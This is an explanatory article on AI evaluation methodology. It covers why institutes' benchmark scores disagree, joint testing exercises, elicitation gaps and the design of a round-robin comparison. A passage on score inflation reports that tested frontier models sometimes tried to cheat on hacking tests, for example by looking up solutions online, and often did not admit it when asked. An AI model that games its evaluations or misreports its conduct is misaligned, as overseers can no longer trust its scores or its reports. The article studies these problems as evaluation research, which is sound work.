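Developers still use these scores to compare models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined the reports that accompanied 40 open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developer had copied some or all of its rivals' scores from other reports, and only eight developers had rerun the rival models in one common set-up. A developer's own figures may also differ between reports. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists V4 Pro at 92.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, 2.3 points above DeepSeek's figure from April. The April report described a preview version, so the model may have changed, although the table uses the same name for it.

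## What happened when several organisations tested the same AI model together?

Reuel and colleagues had to match up scores that evaluators had published separately, usually without the settings they had used. Organisations that plan their tests of a model together can agree on settings first and look for the cause of any difference in scores afterwards. Government institutes and two developers have run several joint exercises since late 2024, but only two of the exercises produced separate scores for the same model on the same tasks.

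### Testing before release

In autumn 2024, the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before its release. They did the same with OpenAI's o1 that winter. Both institutes had early access to each model and discussed methods and findings with each other, but each ran its own tests on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes these tests as "separate but complementary".

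To test hacking ability, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, while UK AISI used its own collection. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, so only the US result is available.

The o1 results show how hard it is to interpret tests arranged like this. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges (45 per cent) and the best older model solved 14 (35 per cent). The British test had 47 challenges, 32 of them developed privately. o1 solved 79 per cent of those rated suitable for a technical non-expert, while the best older model solved 90 per cent. Both solved 46 per cent of those at apprentice level.

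o1 appeared better at hacking than its predecessors in the American test but no better in the British one. One institute's challenges may have suited o1 better, or one institute may have drawn out more of its ability. The institutes received a version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so they adapted their harnesses to help it recover from errors. The published error bars account for the choice of challenges but not the design of the harness. Without a challenge that both institutes ran, nobody can separate the two explanations.

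### Three institutes and one open model

The British and American institutes also worked with Singapore's on the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its inaugural meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) still used the old name in July 2025. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now CAISI, which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

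The exercise used Llama-3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model. All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. US AISI alone also ran a test in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives each institute's score:

| | Singapore | UK | US |
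|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, and two had used the same eight. When the scores still differed by more than five points, the institutes shared code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text. After the fix, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

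The corrected scores are weaker evidence that the institutes agree, because only Singapore's result changed, and it changed after everyone had seen that it differed from the other two. A key comparison would have hidden the size and direction of the discrepancy from Singapore. The network's open approach was better for finding the fault, but it also made expectation bias possible.

The British and American maths scores still differ by 1.6 points, or about 21 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and the network does not explain the difference. A score of about 95 per cent on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which matches the ± figures. The gap is therefore about twice the combined standard error of the two scores. As with the GPQA-Diamond scores, the real error is smaller if both institutes asked the same questions.

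For the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. US AISI asked the model to reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them, while the other two gave only basic instructions. The 9.4-point spread therefore reflects both the prompts and anything else that differed between the institutes.

### Nine languages and two hacking tests

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's second exercise. It checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The participants shared guidelines for translation and marking. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), breaks the results down by language, including Cantonese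 and Telugu, rather than by institute.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. One, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes mostly translated the tasks and marked the results in their own languages.

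A model could score higher in French than in Farsi because it behaved more safely in French, because the translation caused fewer technical faults, or because the French markers were more lenient. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that some markers forced every case into pass or fail, while others often chose "not applicable". Markers also disagreed about whether an agent that sends someone's personal data to a doctor has done anything wrong. The report even gives two English pass rates for one model, 57 per cent in the Canadian chapter and 60 per cent in the French chapter, apparently for the same runs.

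The hacking strand came closer to an interlaboratory comparison. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges. They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per challenge, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a fixed level of randomness (temperature). Each institute then changed different settings. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the exercise focused on testing methods rather than the models' results.

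Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the runs, with terms for temperature, token limit, prompt and tools but none for the testing institute. If one institute's runs scored lower throughout, the analysis could attribute this to the settings that institute had varied. Three separate baselines would have shown whether this happened, but the results are pooled.

Most settings other than temperature made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and running ten attempts instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty. When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E issued more than twice as many different commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39 per cent. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both attribute this sensitivity to Model F, but the detailed analysis in the main text attributes it to Model E, so the names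 were probably swapped.

The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests that a comparison of scores would have missed. The instructions for one Intercode challenge named a file encrypt.txt when it was called encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another challenge needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. All three institutes used the same challenges, so these faults could lower all their scores in similar ways.

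OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models and published separate reports in August 2025. Each company also tested some of its own models for comparison, so several models went through both sets of tests. But the tests were different, so the exchange produced two assessments of each of these models and no scores that could be compared directly.

### Two pipelines for the same twelve tasks

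The best evidence comes from a joint evaluation that the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes reported in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, examines whether agents leak sensitive information during routine office work, when nobody is attacking them, and whether two independently built environments give the same answer.

Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve. In one of Singapore's scenarios, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting mention that the agent's company may sue the other company, and only internal staff are allowed to know this. In one of Korea's scenarios, the agent passes a customer's request to two outside partners, each of which is allowed to see different details.

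| | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Agent models | A, B and C | the same |
| Runs | 10 per scenario per model | the same |
| Scoring | Model D, with shared criteria | the same |
| Software | its own | built on Inspect AI, a public framework |
| Tools | simulated or local | live or local |
| Simulated user | Model D, in direct conversation | Model D, when the agent calls a tool to ask |
| Limit on a run | 60 steps | 150 messages |

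The models are anonymous. A, B and D are large closed models, and C is a large open-weight one. D scored each run by answering yes-or-no questions about the full record of what the agent did. Most questions were factual, such as whether an email contained an API key (a code that gives access to a service).

A run counts as fully correct and safe if it meets every applicable criterion. The gap in the table is Singapore's rate minus Korea's, and the standard error is calculated as if each run were an independent trial.

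| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Gap (points) | Standard error | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) | +1.7 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Singapore's | B | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) | +23.3 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Singapore's | C | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) | −3.3 | 7.9 | −0.2 |
| Korea's | A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | +1.4 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
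| Korea's | B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | +4.7 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| Korea's | C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | +0.9 | 7.4 | 0.1 |

Five of the six pairs agree within five points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios. A rate p from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 6.4 points for Singapore's result and 6.2 for Korea's. Doubling these gives expanded uncertainties of 12.7 and 12.3, and En, the score that calibration laboratories use, is

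En = (58.3 − 35.0) / √(12.7² + 12.3²) = 23.3 / 17.7 = 1.3

This is above the limit of 1. If the pipelines were equivalent, at least one of six pairs would show a gap this large relative to its error about 5 per cent of the time.

### How large is the error really?

The standard errors in the table are approximate because the runs come in groups of ten, each from a single scenario. When some scenarios are much easier than others, the formula overstates the random error. For example, a model that always passes three scenarios and always fails the other three will score 30 out of 60 every time, so its random error is zero, but the formula gives 6.5 points.

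The five pairs that agree show signs of this. Dividing each pair's gap by its standard error and squaring the result gives five numbers that add up to 0.6, where about 5 would be normal. Sums this low occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

Model B's gap is therefore more significant than it looks. In one of Singapore's scenarios, onboarding new employees, Model B was fully correct and safe in all ten runs at both institutes. The whole gap comes from the other five scenarios, where Singapore counted 25 successes in 50 runs and Korea 11. The same calculation on those 50 runs gives an En of 1.5, and any differences in difficulty among those five scenarios would raise it.

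But the institutes' results may also differ for reasons specific to a scenario. If one simulated tool returns confusing text in Korea's pipeline, all ten runs of that scenario may go worse, and two such scenarios could produce most of the gap. The result is good evidence that the pipelines differed on these tasks, but six scenarios are too few to tell us much about how far they would differ on others.

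### Where Model B lost its runs

On Singapore's scenarios, all 60 of Model B's runs were fully safe in Singapore and 59 were in Korea. The gap is therefore about whether the agent did its job. Singapore's judge found that Model B had missed 28 of 320 correctness criteria, and Korea's found that it had missed 46. The two rates of criteria met, 91.3 and 85.6 per cent, are much closer than the rates of perfect runs. Most imperfect runs had missed only one criterion, so 18 extra misses made 14 more runs imperfect.

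Baek and colleagues do not identify the cause. The simulated user is a more likely explanation than the limits on steps and messages, which are unlikely to be responsible because neither institute reported any unfinished runs on Singapore's scenarios. Singapore's software alternates between the agent and the user, so the agent may get another turn to notice an omission, whereas in Korea's pipeline the user speaks only when the agent chooses to ask. However, the same difference applied to Models A and C, which scored about the same at both institutes.

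In about 5 per cent of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user also began to act as an assistant. In one case the "user" offered to find the meeting notes and schedule the meeting, and the agent replied that it had already finished. Baek and colleagues believe that these lapses did not affect the scores.

The judge could also have contributed. People checked a tenth of the runs, only six for each model on each institute's scenarios. For Model B on Singapore's scenarios, they agreed with the judge on all 61 criteria in Singapore's runs and on 59 of 61 in Korea's. If about 3 per cent of the judge's verdicts on Korea's runs were wrong, and every error counted against the agent, the errors would account for roughly ten of the 18 extra misses. But this estimate is based on two disputed verdicts, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

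High agreement on single criteria can also hide larger disagreement about whole runs. In Singapore's sample, people and the judge agreed on 99.3 per cent of criteria but on only 91.7 per cent of runs, because one disputed verdict can change the result for a run. In Korea's sample they agreed on 95.6 per cent of criteria, with a low of 88 per cent for Model B on Korea's scenarios. The two institutes' overall scores agree well there, perhaps partly by luck.

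### Unfinished runs and questions that did not apply

The institutes treated unfinished runs differently. Singapore excluded 17 runs of Korea's scenarios because they had reached the step limit, while Korea excluded none. Singapore's totals are therefore 56, 55 and 52 instead of 60 per model. If Singapore had counted its 17 excluded runs as failures, its rates would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 per cent, within two percentage points of Korea's for every model.

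The exclusions matter more for the share of criteria met. On Korea's scenarios, Model C met 89.7 per cent of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 74.2 per cent in Korea's. Singapore's figure would fall to 79.0 per cent if Model C's eight excluded runs were counted as missing every criterion. The decision to exclude those runs could therefore account for up to about two thirds of the gap.

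Some safety questions apply only if the agent has reached a certain step. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it, so the judge marks the question "not applicable" and the safety rate leaves it out. The judge used this label more often on Korea's runs in all six pairs. For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, it did so for 37 of 290 criteria in Korea's runs and 6 of 290 in Singapore's. Either the agents did not get as far in Korea's pipeline or the judge applied the label more readily there. The institutes' safety rates cover different sets of situations, even though they come from the same questions.

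### What a shared judge hides

Subtracting one institute's score from the other's removes any error they share, and both institutes used Model D to play the user and mark the runs. If Model D misses a certain kind of leak, both safety rates are too high and the gap between them stays the same. In the network's third exercise, two judge models disagreed with human markers in 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. Baek and colleagues found much closer agreement with human markers using narrow factual questions, but humans checked only 36 runs from each institute.

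The human markers also used the same criteria as the judge, so their marks could show whether D had applied the criteria correctly but not whether the criteria were right. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but read only the titles. The judge considered this safe because the agent had never seen the sensitive data. A human marker considered the question not applicable because the agent had not faced the risk. Two institutes that wrote their own criteria might have settled this differently and published different safety rates for the same behaviour. With shared criteria, both would have followed the same rule, whether or not it was the right one.

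Some findings seem to hold despite the different pipelines. In a scenario where a pushy customer demands the names and prices of suppliers, Model B met every safety criterion at both institutes. Models A and C met between 43 and 58 per cent of them, although they did the rest of the task almost perfectly. A user choosing a customer service agent would reach the same conclusion from either institute's results. On correctness, they would reach different conclusions, because Model B met the most criteria overall in Singapore's runs and Model A did in Korea's.

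### One score from two institutes

A month later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a single set of results. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of 41 software vulnerabilities, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

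None of these figures is attributed to one institute. A joint result is convenient for officials, who get one answer, and the two institutes may have caught each other's mistakes. But readers cannot tell whether the institutes would have reached the same score independently.

Institutes rarely duplicate each other's work, partly because long agent tests are expensive. In the network's third exercise, removing a single tool increased Model E's token use on Intercode by 604 million. The participants divided the settings and the analysis among themselves to save effort. Institutes also have little time before a release, and they may not want to share or publish their most sensitive tests.

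The network also had a practical reason to study settings. An evaluator who learns that a high temperature lowers a model's score can change the temperature, while one who learns that Korea's scores are lower than Singapore's doesn't know what to change until someone finds the cause. But such a study, like Youden's designs, covers only the factors its organisers think to vary. Neither institute had predicted a difference that would give Model B 14 fewer successful runs in Korea and barely affect Models A and C.

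## Why does testing effort make AI evaluators disagree in one direction?

Singapore and Korea had agreed on the models, the scenarios and the scoring criteria, so neither institute was trying much harder than the other. Evaluators that work separately often differ in effort as well, and less effort usually leads to a lower score.

Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which these techniques improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

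An evaluator that puts too little effort into testing can miss an ability the model has. If a task requires the model to run a program and the harness has no tool for that, the model fails. Evaluators much more rarely credit a model with an ability it lacks, because a poor set-up does not help it solve a problem that is beyond it. In a typical hacking challenge the answer is a long hidden string, and a model that cannot break in has almost no chance of guessing it. Guessing scores 25 per cent on average on a multiple-choice test with four options, but the evaluator can allow for that in advance.

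An evaluator's result can therefore be written as

score = capability − elicitation gap + noise

Capability is the average score the model would get with the best set-up that anyone could reasonably provide. The elicitation gap is how much lower the average score is with this evaluator's set-up, so it is zero or positive. Noise is the randomness in the model's answers, which can raise or lower the score.

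The formula for laboratories had a bias term in place of the elicitation gap. Laboratory biases can be positive or negative, so they roughly cancel in an average, as the random-effects model assumes. Elicitation gaps never raise a score, so they cannot cancel.

The gap is never negative partly because of how capability is defined, so the definition has to specify what counts as reasonable. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which each doubling of the token budget (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) raised the success rate by about the same amount. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, nobody knows where it would level off, so an evaluator can only define capability up to some limit, such as 50 million tokens per attempt.

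### Why the average misleads

Suppose four evaluators test the same model snapshot on the same tasks and report 58, 55, 41 and 36 per cent. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The model's true capability is 57 per cent, but the evaluators don't know this.

| Evaluator | Capability | Elicitation gap | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 0 | +1 | 58 |
| B | 57 | 1 | −1 | 55 |
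| C | 57 | 15 | −1 | 41 |
| D | 57 | 20 | −1 | 36 |

The mean is 47.5, which is at least 6.5 points from every evaluator's result and 9.5 points below the capability. The median, 48, is not much closer to the capability. If a proficiency test used the mean as its assigned value and 5 points as its standard deviation, A would get a z score of 2.1 and a warning, even though its result is the most accurate.

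Adding evaluators does not correct the mean. With forty evaluators and the same mix of gaps, the mean would be near 48 with a standard uncertainty of about 1.5, so the 95 per cent interval would run from 45 to 51, which excludes the correct value.

### Why the best score is too high

The maximum, 58, is a much better estimate here, but it is biased upwards. If four evaluators all had a gap of zero, their scores would differ only by noise, which would usually have raised the highest one. The largest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 3, the bias is about 3 points. It would be 1.7 points for two evaluators and 4.6 for ten.

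The bias is smaller when the gaps differ. In the example, the maximum almost always comes from A or B, so it averages only 1.2 points above the capability. But if all four harnesses lacked the same useful tool, the maximum could be far too low, and comparing the scores would not reveal the error.

The noise part of this bias is easy to remove by having the highest-scoring evaluator repeat the test and counting only the repeat. In the example, the repeat would average about 56.6, because the noise that affected which evaluator scored highest doesn't carry over to the new run.

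### How large the gaps are

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured part of the gap on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the early part with a summary so that the model could continue. The table shows the average gain relative to the budget evaluators typically use, or to the top of the range if they typically use a range of budgets.

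| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

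The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only twelve problems, each worth 8 points. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because typical budgets are already generous. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two tests when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, perhaps because the models lacked the medical knowledge or the grader could not recognise better answers.

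UK AISI uses hacking challenges to estimate each model's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes four times in five. For the best current models, the estimate is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Two institutes could run the same challenges without a mistake and report horizons that differ sevenfold because they set different budgets.

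The difference also grows over time, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. Among models released over the past year, UK AISI's estimate of the time horizon rose about 60 per cent more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The estimates of an evaluator that keeps a low limit will therefore fall further and further below those of one with a high limit, and no fixed correction will make them agree.

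### When more effort changes nothing

In the 2025 agent exercise, doubling the limit to 5 million tokens hardly helped, even though one of the two models had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts on the harder test. UK AISI and its partners found that in 55 per cent of this model's runs, two consecutive steps of reasoning were nearly identical, so a longer run mostly produced more repetition.

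This result was probably due mainly to the models tested. UK AISI and the security company Irregular later compared models released before November 2025 with newer ones and found that the older models gained less from large budgets. About 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, far more than the 2025 exercise allowed.

Other kinds of effort can also fail. In the same exercise, two more elaborate prompts lowered one model's success rate on the easier test from 67.5 to about 62 per cent, though the analysis of all the runs found that prompts had no significant effect. Removing a single tool had no significant effect either, because the models worked around its absence, for example by starting Python from the command line. An evaluator can therefore spend more time and money than another without having a smaller gap.

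None of these experiments included fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), so the figures exclude any ability that only fine-tuning would bring out.

### Errors that raise a score

The formula so far has no term for errors that make a model look better than it is. There are several, so a fuller version is

score = capability − elicitation gap + inflation + noise

where inflation is also never negative.

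Training on test questions inflates a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems they used. Such contamination raises the scores reported by every evaluator that uses the same questions, so it does not make evaluators disagree.

Another source of disagreement is a model that exploits the test instead of doing the task. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tests, for example by looking for the solution online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of 475 runs each. More capable models did not try more often.

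These figures include failed attempts to cheat. The model with the highest rate would have scored 14 points higher if every attempt had succeeded undetected on a task it would otherwise have failed. The real effect on UK AISI's published scores should be much smaller, because staff read the transcripts and know of no successful cheating that they missed. But staff could only rule out cheating they were able to recognise. The automated monitor that counted the attempts may also have missed some, and the models often did not admit to cheating when asked.

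METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the way evaluators treat cheating can greatly change a result. The highest score is therefore less trustworthy, since it may come from the evaluator that checked least for cheating. If A's 58 per cent in the example included 6 points from exploited tasks, its corrected score would be 52, and B's 55 would be the best result.

Some forms of elicitation probably also create chances to cheat. Internet access lets a model look up documentation, but also search for the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for independent evaluators, *Best Practice*, recommends switching off internet access where it is not essential. This removes one source of inflated scores but may widen the elicitation gap.

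The evaluator can also inflate the score by tuning its set-up on the test itself. Suppose it tries ten equally good prompts, runs each on the full test and reports the highest score. With noise of 3 points, that score is on average 4.6 points too high, the same bias as taking the best of ten evaluators. The excess could be larger if the evaluator rewrites the prompt to fix the tasks the model failed. Epoch AI cites this risk as a reason to be cautious about building a separate harness for each model.

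The network's remedy is to split the tasks. The evaluator explores with two to five of them, uses 70 to 80 per cent to choose its settings, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for one final run. This removes the bias but leaves few tasks for the final run. If a benchmark has 100 tasks, 25 might be left, and if the model solves half of those, the standard error is about 10 points. That is larger than the bias itself, so splitting works best for big benchmarks. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each part matters more.

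### Is a low score still only a lower bound?

A low score is strictly a lower bound on what a model can do only if nothing has inflated it and the noise is small, though evaluators often describe it as one. If a model scores 36 per cent and 10 of those points come from leaked questions, it has demonstrated an ability of only 26 per cent.

Errors that overstate a model's ability are easier to find than errors that understate it. To look for cheating, an evaluator reads the transcripts of the successful runs, which are limited in number. To show that a model cannot do a task, the evaluator would have to rule out every untried prompt, tool and budget. The transcript of a failed run may show that the model ran out of tokens, but not whether more tokens would have helped. The exception is contamination, which is hard to detect because a memorized answer can look like honest work.

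A lucky success can also make a model look more capable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it solved the task in at least two independent attempts. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task by luck on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 23 per cent of the time, but at least twice only 2 per cent of the time.

Evaluators can also check whether the token budget is still limiting the score. McFadyen and colleagues took the rise in the score between half the maximum budget and the full budget, then divided it by log₁₀(2), or 0.30, to get the rise expected from ten times as many tokens. They treated anything below 1 point as weak growth. A score that rises from 50 to 52 per cent over the last doubling gives 6.6 points, so 52 per cent is still a lower bound. One that rises from 50 to 50.2 per cent gives 0.7 points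 and has nearly levelled off. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on UK AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million.

A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one because it means only that extra tokens no longer help with this harness. A different harness might still raise the score.

Treating a score as a lower bound therefore seems sound when the test has private tasks, settings fixed in advance and checked transcripts. On a public benchmark with none of these safeguards, a score could be too high or too low, and a careful evaluator's low score may be closer to the truth than a careless evaluator's high one.

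### Average or best performance

Whether an elicitation gap is an error depends on the purpose of the test. If a company will use the model with a simple prompt and a small token budget, and Evaluator D's set-up is similar, D's 36 per cent may be the best forecast of the company's results. The network suggests reporting the average score for typical use and worst-case figures for risk assessment. Epoch AI makes a related distinction, recommending one standard harness for comparing models and the best available products for finding out what is possible.

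For risk, the relevant set-up is the one a capable attacker would use. UK AISI varies its elicitation to match the skills and budgets of different kinds of attacker. Money may not be much of an obstacle, since an attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds once in twenty tries costs $200 per success. That success rate would make the model useless for most office work, but an attacker could easily afford $200.

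Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is reasonable for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked. It is much less reasonable when the user cannot tell which answer is right. Someone asking about a symptom, for example, gets one answer and usually cannot check it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The success rate rose from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench and from 67 to 70 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer within an attempt counted, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

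## How would a round robin of AI evaluators be run?

The organiser of a comparison first has to decide what it is for, because measuring a model's usefulness to an attacker takes different tests from measuring its usefulness to an office worker. IUPAC advises against the name "round robin" because it doesn't specify the purpose. The comparison described here would measure how much evaluators' results differ and identify which of their choices cause the differences. So far, at most three institutes have published separate scores for one model on the same tasks, and those three compared notes while still debugging. A fuller exercise would have ten or more evaluators, one fixed model, sealed results and a coordinator that does not take part.

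### Three tiers

The evaluators would test the model three times, with more freedom in some tiers than in others.

| Tier | The coordinator fixes | The evaluator chooses | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness | Tasks, harness, settings, grading | Nothing, in principle | Faulty installation, connection errors |
| Own harness | Tasks, grading, maximum budget | Harness, prompts, tools | The same, plus elicitation |
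| Free method | The question and the maximum budget | Everything else | The same, plus the choice of tasks and grading |

Suppose that, after the scatter between repeat runs is removed, the evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point with a shared harness, 5 when each uses its own harness and elicitation, and 9 when each also chooses its own tasks and grading. The variances are 1, 25 and 81. If the causes are independent, harnesses and elicitation contribute a variance of 25 − 1 = 24, which is a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The choice of tasks and grading contributes 81 − 25 = 56, or 7.5 points. Independence is doubtful, because an evaluator with good engineers may do better at everything.

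In the own-harness tier, the evaluators send the model's answers to the coordinator, who grades them all. This follows advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to use the same scoring criteria and graders in every comparison, but to hold prompts and settings constant only when the comparison's purpose requires it.

The coordinator needs to set a precise question for the free-method tier, or the evaluators will answer different ones, as the teams analysing the football data may have done. The question could be what share of one-day hacking tasks the model can complete at up to $60 an attempt, where a one-day task is one that takes a skilled person a working day. This tier should come first and the shared harness last. Otherwise evaluators could copy the coordinator's tasks and settings, and their methods would look more alike than they normally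 are.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

A model's name does not identify it precisely enough. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version and a "railfree" one. If two evaluators had each received one of these versions, they would have tested different items under the same name. The coordinator therefore has to specify the model's files, the software that serves it, any hidden instructions, the safeguards and the reasoning effort.

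With an open-weight model, each evaluator can confirm that it has the same files as the coordinator by comparing checksums, short strings that change if any part of a file changes. Identical files can still give different scores on different serving software, so the coordinator should supply that software too. With a closed model, the developer would keep one frozen copy on its own servers, and all evaluators would connect to it.

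The network lists several ways a frozen copy can still go wrong, including compression of the model, software bugs and changes made by the company hosting it. It advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This finds faults but can bias evaluators towards the scores they expect. In a round robin, the coordinator can instead check each evaluator's connection by sending probe questions through it at the start, every week and at the end. These questions do not count towards any score, and the coordinator tells the evaluator only whether the connection is working properly.

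The coordinator cannot simply compare the text of the answers, because a model's output can vary even with the randomness setting at zero. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, sent eight open models identical requests to list the parts of a prompt. The average overlap between two lists from the same model ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical.

The coordinator can compare success rates instead. With 200 probe questions and ten answers to each, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of at most 1.1 points, and the difference between two connections has a standard error of at most 1.6. This comparison would reliably detect only gaps well above 3 points. A better check uses logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, because a change in the model can show up in them long before it turns a right answer into a wrong one.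 According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI developers includes logits in the access outside evaluators should get.

### Hidden tasks and sealed results

The coordinator writes new tasks for each round, so the model cannot have trained on them and no evaluator has a published score to aim for. A NIST (2026) programme is a partial precedent. It tests models on data their developers have never seen and publishes the scores with their uncertainties. It launched with three tests and results from one model. Because NIST runs all the tests itself, the programme cannot show how much results differ between evaluators.

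Hidden tasks may not stay hidden, because a developer that hosts the model can read every prompt. The coordinator should therefore use each set of tasks for only one round.

Before getting access to the model, each evaluator writes down its settings and how it will analyse the results. The network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. By the deadline, the evaluator sends the coordinator its score, its uncertainty and the full logs, and publishes a checksum of the submission so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. After the coordinator opens the results, an evaluator that finds a fault can publish a corrected score next to the original.

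Sarkar's study shows why the analysis should be fixed in advance. Some prompts had been tested more than once, and the choice between two equally defensible rules for merging the results changed four of the eight rows in the ranking and moved the headline figure by 7 points. Sarkar also recalculated the ranking on many randomly redrawn sets of prompts. The worst model kept its place in 99 per cent of these rankings, but the top two kept theirs in only 68 per cent.

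The submissions also need a common format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes one, EveryEvalEver, which records who produced a result, which model and settings they used, and what the score means. Contributors may leave fields blank and often do. Model providers named the platform that served the model in only 2 per cent of cases and gave settings such as randomness in less than 25 per cent. A coordinator should reject incomplete submissions, although blanks make sense for a public archive meant to collect as many results as possible.

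### Runs that fail
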